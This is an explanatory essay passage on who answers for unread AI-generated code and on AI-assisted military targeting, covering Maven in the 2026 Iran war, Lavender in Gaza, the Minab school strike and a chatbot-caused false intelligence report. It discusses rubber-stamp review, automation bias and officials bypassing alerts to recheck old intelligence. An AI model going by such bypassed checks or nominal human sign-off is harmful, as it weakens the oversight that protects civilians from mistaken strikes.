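Skipping review matters more where a claimant does have to prove fault. A court would ask whether the company took reasonable care, and its answer might depend on what similar companies do. A company that didn't read the code controlling an oven's heating element would look careless if most similar companies did, but might look normal if most had replaced reading with tests and AI review. The blogger Voss explains that under AB 316, a 2025 California law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in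 defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves the ordinary rules about fault in place.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Open-source projects generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability, according to research that Rahman and colleagues summarise. The Linux kernel project, for example, forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. A person must add it after reviewing the code and accepting responsibility for it. LLVM, a compiler project, asks contributors to read everything an AI has written for them before they ask anyone else to review it. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024.

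A maintainer usually can't tell whether a contributor has read the code, so these policies depend partly on honesty. Projects that adopted one had more disclosure and longer review discussions, according to a study that Rahman and colleagues cite, but projects that were already strict may have been more likely to adopt a policy. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey, 29.3 percent of practitioners said unclear ownership would make them pause review of an AI's change, compared with 14.6 percent for a person's change.

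People responsible for open-source code seldom have to pay for damage it causes. Licences usually disclaim liability as far as the law allows, and the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a product is still liable for that product. Maintainers mainly want someone who can explain a change and will come back to fix it. A user who has never looked at the code their agent wrote may be unable to do either.

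### Seemann's argument about knowledge and liability

The programmer Mark Seemann separates the question of how anyone can know that code works from the question of who is to blame if it doesn't. His view on the first has softened. In the ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (March 2026), he called it fundamentally risky to be unaware of the code and said he wouldn't use unsupervised agents for anything important. By October he was comparing unread code to self-driving cars.

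Seemann's view of liability stayed much the same. He argues that even if AI-driven development produced fewer defects than people do, some would still reach users. A company can correct a wrong discount and apologise, but a defect could also give someone a fatal dose of radiation. After a serious failure, he expects a court to ask who signed off on the release, because it can sentence a person but not an AI model. He doubts that AI companies will accept the blame, since they can say they never meant anyone to use their systems unsupervised. Managers may say they paid the engineer to handle the technical side. He warns that the person blamed is usually someone at the bottom of the organisation.

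Seemann cites as a precedent James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions fraud. But Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy and admitted helping to design software that cheated on emissions tests. Prosecutors would have a much harder case against an engineer who unknowingly released a bug, unless that engineer had been extremely careless. The oven's owner would not normally sue a programmer either, because the EU directive makes companies such as the manufacturer liable, not their employees. Seemann's warning is more convincing about jobs and reputations, since an employer needs far less evidence to dismiss someone.

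He predicts that people will "play the odds", and compares them to drivers in Denmark, where the traffic authority approved Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026 on the condition that the person behind the wheel stays responsible for the car. An engineer who releases unread code is in a worse position than those drivers, because the engineer may have nothing to look at except passed tests. A driver can see a cyclist ahead and brake, even if long hours of smooth driving make them slow to react.

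### Answering for code that one could not have read

A company might name one engineer to answer for the work of five colleagues' agents. At the pace of OpenAI's team, reading all the code would take her about 38 hours a day. If a faulty line gets through, she can explain what happened, and the company can compensate the customer. But blaming her for missing the line would be unfair because she had no chance to read it, and threatening to blame her wouldn't help her read faster.

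She could fairly be blamed for decisions within her power, such as letting agents change the payment code without a staged release or ignoring an AI reviewer's warning because a deadline was close. But this is fair only if she has the authority to stop a release and enough information to know when to use it. Otherwise her approval is nominal, and putting her name on the form hides a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

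American law already requires chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports and accept responsibility for the controls behind them, although none could check every transaction. This is reasonable partly because they can demand evidence and change the controls, and because outside auditors test those controls at many companies. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, tells auditors not to rely on the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. An engineer who answers for unread code needs a similarly independent source of evidence, which an AI reviewer built on the same model as the one that wrote the code may not provide.

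In interviews and simulated reviews described by Rahman and colleagues, Alami and colleagues found that peer review turned an author's individual responsibility for code into a responsibility the team shared. Replacing the human reviewer with an AI disrupted this, because authors and reviewers no longer answered to each other. An engineer who used to share responsibility with a colleague may then carry it alone.

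A company can partly judge whether its named people have real authority by how often they refuse a change. At the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, developers have the final say on AI-generated code and reject about 70 percent of it before it goes live, according to the division's software modernisation lead in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. That rate shows the developers are free to refuse code, but it doesn't show how many refusals were right, and they might reject less from a better model.

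## How does AI help choose targets, and why do militaries want it?

There is no public statistic comparable to Dahlgren's 70 percent for code that shows how often American commanders reject targets AI helped find. Outsiders therefore have to judge target review from descriptions of the software, strike counts and officials' statements. Much of this evidence comes from the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

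### How Maven finds and ranks targets

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir largely built. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have computers sort through drone video. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel now use the system, up from about 20,000 in May 2025.

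Maven combines drone and satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024, U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes including printouts from terminals in different places.

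Suppose Iran drives a missile launcher through a town. Maven could help American forces attack it in roughly these steps:

1. An image-recognition model detects the launcher in drone video and puts a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the label.
2. Maven compares the sighting with other data. In an example from The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, an Iranian mentions on the messaging app Telegram that a launcher passed their house, and Maven matches this with satellite data on signals from military radios. The target gets a confidence level based on the underlying data.
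3. Users can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
4. When a user selects the launcher, Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, taking account of distance, fuel and how soon each could strike.
5. Maven passes the request up the chain of command for approval, as Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes. After the strike, it can use damage assessments to produce a new list of targets.

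The software's method for ranking targets is not public. A commander who approves targets in ranked order accepts that method, even after checking that each target is lawful.

### What Claude did inside Maven

Maven also uses language models, and from late 2024 it used Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use, but does not recommend targets itself. The Economist reported that Claude did not identify objects in images. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scanned and summarised documents.

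Unnamed sources told the BBC that Claude and other language models received data from satellite images and drone video, helped identify potential targets, and helped write one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. The Washington Post reported that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

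Some of these accounts are compatible. "The system" may mean Maven as a whole, and a model that finds the six messages mentioning a launcher among thousands has helped identify a target even if other software adds that target to the list. Summarising can also affect the human check, because an officer who reads only a one-page report has no reason to object if it omits a message about families moving into a building.

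None of this reporting officially confirms what Claude did. The Pentagon did confirm in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over terms of use. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had replaced them, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

### Where people approve a target

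At CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa, Florida, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists. Weapons specialists and lawyers review the database, and planners then turn the results into orders, typically for two days ahead. A former American commander told The Economist that a lawyer explains the consequences of a strike but leaves the decision to the commander.

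The Economist reports that people approve each target except in extreme circumstances, such as when air defences face many incoming missiles. Former officers and other experts told Albergotti that reviewers would normally look at a fixed target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on 11 March that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He also said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when, which commits CENTCOM to a formal human decision. He didn't say how long people had for each target or what evidence they saw, and DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name the AI systems.

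*The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, said it was unclear how, and how much, American forces used Maven in Iran. Officials have since said that American forces used it to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. Maven's role could still have been anything from finding a new target to assigning an aircraft to one that analysts had found years earlier. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also concludes that it remains unclear how much human oversight the AI functions have.

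### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). By 9 April, the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to CENTCOM figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

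The table combines Caine's figure with the 13-day total in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and the White House's 38-day total, which Klare reports.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Next 12 days | About 5,000 | About 420 |
| Next 25 days | About 7,000 | About 280 |

Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, estimates that the United States and Israel together struck about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing Iran. The American-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit just over 3,000, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). Airwars warns that such comparisons are imperfect, because armed forces may report targets, strikes or bombs, and one target may take several strikes.

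Attacking a thousand targets in a day means attacking one every 86 seconds on average. Review can take longer per target because it can start long before the first missile is launched.

Maven may also be able to produce targets much faster than forces can attack them. Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day with language models, compared with fewer than 100 before AI. American forces struck about 340 a day on average. If these figures are right, staff could have discarded most of the software's targets, but nobody has published how many they did discard.

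### How many targets were ready before the war

Caine said the operation resulted from "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" against this set of targets. He said missiles and other long-range weapons had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets". The Economist reports that Israel brought a list of thousands of targets to the joint planning. Albergotti's sources said fixed sites such as bases probably came from a CENTCOM list compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets.

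No official has said how many of the first 1,000 targets were on a list before the war. The high first-day count could reflect a large stock of prepared targets, but it could also reflect an opening attack that used more aircraft and missiles than commanders could send every day.

How much time reviewers could have had for each target depends heavily on how many targets they had studied before the war. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 new targets. If they had already studied 800 of the 1,000 and needed 15 minutes to recheck each one, the rechecks would take 200 of their 480 hours, leaving 84 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. The first day's pace is therefore weak evidence that reviewers had no time to think.

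Reviewers may have been under more pressure in the later weeks, when there were fewer strikes but more of the targets were probably new. On 11 March, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces had struck about 5,500 targets by then and went on to strike more than 7,000 others. Some of these may have been lower on the original list, but if Trump was even roughly right, staff must have found others during the fighting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), citing Axios, reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington the list was mostly exhausted.

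When targets are prepared early, people have more time to examine them, but the information can go out of date, as it apparently had for the school in Minab that an American missile hit on the first day. In *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for RUSI, Burak Oktenli argues that the tempo left no time to check whether the data were current. He contrasts this with the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had matched each weapon to its target in advance.

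Oktenli's explanation works better for targets found during the war than for fixed sites. If reviewers had a day or two to look at a base, the speed of the attack didn't prevent them from checking it, although the length of the list may have. He concedes that a few closely watched nuclear sites were an easier problem and that armies can't script every operation. Neither point weakens his narrower proposal that the procedure should require someone to confirm that the information is current, however fast the operation moves.

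### More intelligence than analysts can read

The most persuasive reason for using AI is that sensors collect more than people can look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI was analysing more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, according to Chatham House.

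Officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. At a minute a page, reading them would take 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Without software to sort this material, most of it would go unread, including messages that show civilians living in a building.

However, analysts who check the yellow boxes may not look at the rest of the picture. If the model misses an ambulance beside the launcher, the reviewer may miss it too. The West Point experiment could not have measured such errors of omission. Models can also perform worse in conditions unlike those in their training data. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm's performance had worsened as the weather changed. They could notice this because they were still comparing its output with the pictures.

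AI also saves labour. In army exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts could spend far longer analysing each target.

How much time people have to review each target depends on how many targets commanders ask for. A European general told The Economist that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped to reach 3,000. With the same staff, 300 targets a day would leave a thirtieth as much time for each. Probasco reports that army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject targets. Twenty people sharing that work equally would have 72 seconds per decision.

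Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that would cut the work per strike from four hours to about 14 seconds. He was defending his own company's product, and his figures cover planning strikes, not approving them. A commander could assign the other 49 people to check the targets, but one person could not both plan the strikes and check the targets in four hours.

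### Acting before the target moves

A missile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so the people it is aiming at may die if the decision to strike it takes too long. Faster information also protects aircrews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A pilot who learns of an anti-aircraft missile that quickly can turn away, and this doesn't require removing any check on strikes.

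CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees similar gains in supplying ammunition and in planning each day's flights, which now follows a 72-hour cycle. These uses suggest that armies can adopt AI without giving up careful review. Software could save hours in finding an aircraft, and staff could spend some of that time examining the target.

Approving a strike in seconds gains little when the target is a factory or headquarters that will still be there tomorrow. RUSI's researchers ask whether people deliberate any faster now that machines have sped up the rest of the process, and warn that technology could drive human decisions. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who fears that automation bias could reduce human approval to a formality. Neither concern is evidence that this happened in Iran, but Cooper's assurance that humans decide doesn't address them.

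### Cross-checking and old information

Combining sources can make it easier to tell what a target is. If a blurred picture could show either a fuel tanker or a missile launcher, signals from a military radio at the same spot make the launcher more likely. An officer told The Economist that Maven and similar tools tend to identify civilian objects better than an analyst under pressure might.

Agreement between sources adds nothing if they share their mistakes, for instance because two databases copied a third. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, warns that design flaws can cause outsized problems when militaries rely so heavily on software to combine intelligence. Even if a confidence rating is accurate, about 50 of every 1,000 targets rated at 95 percent will be mistakes, and a commander can't tell from the rating which ones.

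The Economist considers modern American and Israeli systems far better than earlier ones at limiting civilian casualties per strike, but total casualties can still rise if militaries strike more often. If AI halved the harm from each strike but led to ten times as many strikes, civilian harm would be five times as high. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the United States introduced early military AI there, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The increase could have other causes, such as looser rules for strikes, and today's software is much more capable. But supporters of the claim that AI makes strikes more precise have not published results from Iran that would settle it, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance there, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

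Albergotti makes a stronger case for using AI to look for signs that a target has changed. Software can compare new satellite pictures with old ones, search public websites for a clinic at the address, and hold back any target whose latest picture is more than, say, 30 days old. It can do this for all 13,000 targets, whereas tired reviewers may skip some. These checks would strengthen human review by giving reviewers evidence that the original list left out.

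Such checks work only if someone builds them in and acts on the results. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would normally send a target for detailed image comparison only if they noticed an anomaly, so the software might never examine a building that looked normal to them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. Palantir says it has since added AI agents to check a step in the process that the company doesn't manage. However, a barracks that has become a clinic may look the same from above. If the software flags half the target list, staff may also start dismissing its warnings, as the Therac-25 operators did with their machine's.

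### Opponents who may not wait

Supporters of faster targeting also argue that an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, claims that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing human decision-makers with AI. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that cutting the time between finding and striking a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

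Iran has not become obsolete. O'Connor reported that almost nine months into the war, it was still attacking American forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Iran's continued fighting is only partial evidence against Karp, because the United States gained control of the air over Iran early and might depend much more on speed in a war with China.

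The argument for removing human review is much stronger for some decisions than for others. A ship's crew facing dozens of missiles may not have time to approve each interception, and armed forces already make an exception for this kind of defense. But a military doesn't need to bomb bridges without review just because its enemy is willing to. Skipping the check may also lead it to waste missiles on decoys and empty buildings.

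### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, militaries have a more concrete reason to take people out of the last stage of an attack, because a pilot may lose control of a drone just before impact. Pilots steer many small attack drones by watching live video over a radio link. Both Russia and Ukraine jam these links, and hills or buildings can block the signal when a drone flies low.

One solution is for the pilot to select a vehicle while the link still works. Software then tracks the vehicle on camera and steers the drone through the final stretch. A person has still chosen the target, so this isn't an autonomous weapon. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if the crew surrenders or a bus pulls up alongside, and the software might lose track of the vehicle and follow the bus instead.

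Jamming can also cut the link before the pilot has found a target. The drone must then abandon the mission or choose a target itself, and only the second option removes human selection. Armies have other ways to keep a pilot in control, such as a thin fibre-optic cable that radio jamming can't affect, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike.

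The case for autonomy under jamming is therefore strongest for a short flight towards a military vehicle that a person has already identified, in a place with few civilians. It doesn't extend to planning at a headquarters, because a jammer near the front can cut a pilot's link to a drone but doesn't stop staff in Tampa from looking at a recent picture of a building before they approve an attack on it.

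## What is known about errors in AI-assisted targeting?

No government has published an error rate for AI-assisted targeting. The public record consists of a few cases that officials leaked to journalists or that led to an official inquiry. Mistaken strikes that kill many people are more likely to become public than those that hit an empty field, so these cases show how errors happen but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

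### Why there is no public error rate

To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know which targets the software proposed, which ones people rejected, and what was really at each location. Armed forces keep most of this secret. The Pentagon has also stopped publishing reports on its weapons tests, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Test reports don't cover mistakes made in war, but they can give outsiders some idea of how well a system works.

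It is often hard to establish what was at a location even after a strike. The attackers may never visit the site, and the explosion destroys much of the evidence. If an air force says it killed a militant and his neighbours say he was a clerk, an outsider may have no way to find out who is right.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose software marks a house as a rocket store and an aircraft bombs it:

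- The house never held rockets. Almost everyone would call this an error.
- The house held rockets until last year, when a family moved in. The records are wrong, but software that repeated them may have worked as its makers intended.
- The house holds rockets, and the explosion kills a family next door that the planners didn't know about. They chose the right building but underestimated the harm to civilians.
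- The planners knew about the family next door and attacked anyway. They made no mistake of fact, though a court might still find the attack unlawful.

An army that counted only strikes on the wrong building would report a much lower error rate than a human rights group that counted every civilian death the planners had not expected. The rate also depends on whether the denominator is the number of objects the software examined or the number of attacks.

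### The Patriot missile in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shows how much that choice matters. It could identify a threat and fire with very little human involvement, though it didn't use modern AI. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American fighter and a British one, killing three crew members, according to Fox News. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

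The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting, and the batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against their own side. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the 18 percent figure unacceptable.

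Both rates are correct. The board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, mistaking one in a million for a missile would account for both accidents. When real enemies are rare, a system can classify almost everything correctly and still be wrong nearly a fifth of the times it fires.

The board found several causes. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by their replies to a coded radio signal performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board considered that design necessary for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

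A psychologist who first worked with the Patriot in the late 1970s explains in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS that the system also has a semi-automatic mode. The board recommended giving operators more control. That would probably have helped, but operators would have had little reason to overrule the system if their screen showed a jet as an incoming missile and they could not check with another radar. Better data from working identification equipment and links between radars would most plausibly have prevented the deaths. None of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, but a crew that fired more slowly might have let one through.

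### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The main account of AI targeting in Gaza is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting. +972 Magazine (2024) identifies each of them only by an initial.

According to these officers, the army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. An older system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings. According to The Conversation, a third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a person on Lavender's list went home, often to their family. An earlier +972 investigation reported that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", but the system has no public error rate.

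+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers could adopt its lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one officer said he and his colleagues often acted as a "rubber stamp". He spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would not show whether a man was a militant.

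Abraham reports that the army knew about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked did not belong to Hamas, because intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. The mistakes included people who shared a militant's name, and police and civil defence workers whose patterns of communication resembled a militant's.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. In a statement to the Guardian, it described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

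The denial conflicts with the officers' account of what the system did, but both sides could be right about review, since the military described its rules and the officers described what they did in practice. Neither side has published records that would settle the question. Testimony from six people with first-hand experience is good evidence of how their own units worked, but weaker evidence of how the whole army did. The Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation because, according to Fortune (2024), +972 shared the officers' accounts with it.

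Before the war, the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Progressive Hub quotes the passage, which comes from a 2021 book he published under a pen name. The passage shows that he wanted faster approval, but not that he supported 20-second checks.

### What a 10 percent error rate would mean

If Lavender wrongly marked 10 percent of 37,000 people, its list contained 3,700 who were not militants. The real number could be quite different even if the officers described the check accurately. If the sample had contained 400 names, a true rate anywhere from 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people, could easily have produced a result of 10 percent by chance. The rate would also have changed whenever the army changed how strong the signs had to be before Lavender marked someone.

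Before the army attacked anyone on the list, someone still had to find the person and approve the attack, and nobody has published how many of the 37,000 it attacked. The 3,700 figure is therefore not an estimate of how many people died because of Lavender's mistakes.

Civilian deaths can exceed the number of people Lavender misidentifies, because its error rate of about 10% leaves out civilians killed in strikes on correctly identified militants. Two of the officers told Abraham that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked. If the army bombed the homes of 100 people on Lavender's list, about ten would be the wrong people. If each of the other 90 strikes killed two of the target's relatives, 180 civilians would die in strikes on correctly identified militants.

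More careful review could have removed some of the wrong names. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through the whole list in about five working weeks, and a hundred analysts spending half an hour on each would need about as long. An army that could wait a few weeks could have done the longer review. But longer review would not have saved the relatives of men whom Lavender had identified correctly. Fewer strikes, especially on junior militants in their homes, would most plausibly have prevented most of the harm that the officers described.

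### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The war had just begun, and the school had told parents to collect their children. After the first missile, the principal moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, and the second hit that area too, according to a Red Crescent doctor whose account appears in Airwars's incident record (2026).

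Within hours of the strike, Iranian media reported 40 deaths, but the toll soon rose. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Egypt Independent. About 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first. In April the local prosecutor lowered an earlier official total of 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Airwars's count is probably the most reliable minimum, because the group checked names against several sources.

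The Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the Iran school strike in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The results were still unpublished about nine months into the war, according to ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* An official told CNN that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further study, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers have also told staff they wanted to hold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

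What the public knows about the causes therefore comes mainly from unnamed officials. Several who worked on the investigation spoke to Bloomberg, whose report appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It gives roughly this sequence:

1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have divided it from the base.
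2. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.
3. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main database for targeting.
4. The main database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
5. Before the war, staff loaded the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

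The New York Times found that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The image's age can't be the whole explanation, because seven years before the attack was early 2019 and the school's playground was visible from space in 2018. The image may have been older than reported, or nobody may have recognised the signs of a school in it.

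According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the military's target-development software contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme the Pentagon had until 2025 for reducing harm to civilians. It called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Hegseth then cut most of the programme's staff, and CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews, while not compulsory, had become routine. Officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but Bloomberg found it unclear whether a review would have raised doubts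 about this site.

### Whether AI contributed to the Minab strike

As far as anyone has shown, AI didn't create the original error in the Minab school strike. People had classified the site as military years earlier and never corrected the entry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. It also doesn't establish which part of Maven put the site among the first day's targets, or whether that part used AI.

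The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed some CENTCOM staff for relying too much on Maven's AI. They said these staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, but could not explain why the staff expected this. If they are right, the staff made an error of omission, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because users can skip a check they wrongly believe the software has done, even when the software does everything its contract requires.

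Maven may also have contributed to the error by speeding up the work. Staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and before the attack on Iran they did much of this work in minutes. But the site had been on record for years, so analysts had many chances to correct the record before anyone was in a hurry. The administration, not the software, set the deadline for a large opening attack.

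Better data is the change most likely to have prevented the strike. If the analyst's 2019 note had reached the main database, someone could have corrected the entry seven years before the war, and the decision would have taken no longer on the day of the strike. A reviewer with a recent picture and enough time to study it could also have stopped the attack. Fewer targets would have left more time for each one, but this site might still have been among them, because it was thought to belong to the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which was high on CENTCOM's list.

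If CNN's sources are right, more warnings would not be enough, which strengthens Oktenli's case for requiring someone to confirm that the information is current.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another case from the Iran war, people caught an AI's error just in time. In spring 2026, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and found that it was false. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) first reported the incident.

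According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to treating as reliable. Its readers had no obvious sign that the central claim came from a chatbot.

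The review worked here partly because the officials could still call off the boarding, and because they went back to the intelligence behind the report, though it is not clear what prompted them to. Better review would most plausibly have prevented the danger altogether, since the analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the original cargo information before sending the report out. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single standard for verifying what these systems produce. Several of CNN's sources also had the impression, which was not measured, that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny.

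### Tests of accuracy

The few public accuracy figures for Maven are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that in 2017, a week after combat trials began, Maven's first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. The tests may have used different objects and conditions, so the drop from 80 to 60 percent doesn't show that Maven got worse.

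Even at 60 percent accuracy, the software could be useful because it can search more images than analysts can. Suppose a day's images contain 1,000 missile launchers and analysts have time to check a tenth of the images. At 84 percent accuracy, the analysts would find about 84 launchers, while software that searched every image at 60 percent accuracy would find 600. But these percentages don't measure how many tractors the software would also mislabel as launchers, which would matter most to people living near those tractors.

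No newer public figures compare Maven with human analysts. Its models have changed a great deal, so the old results are a poor guide to its current performance.

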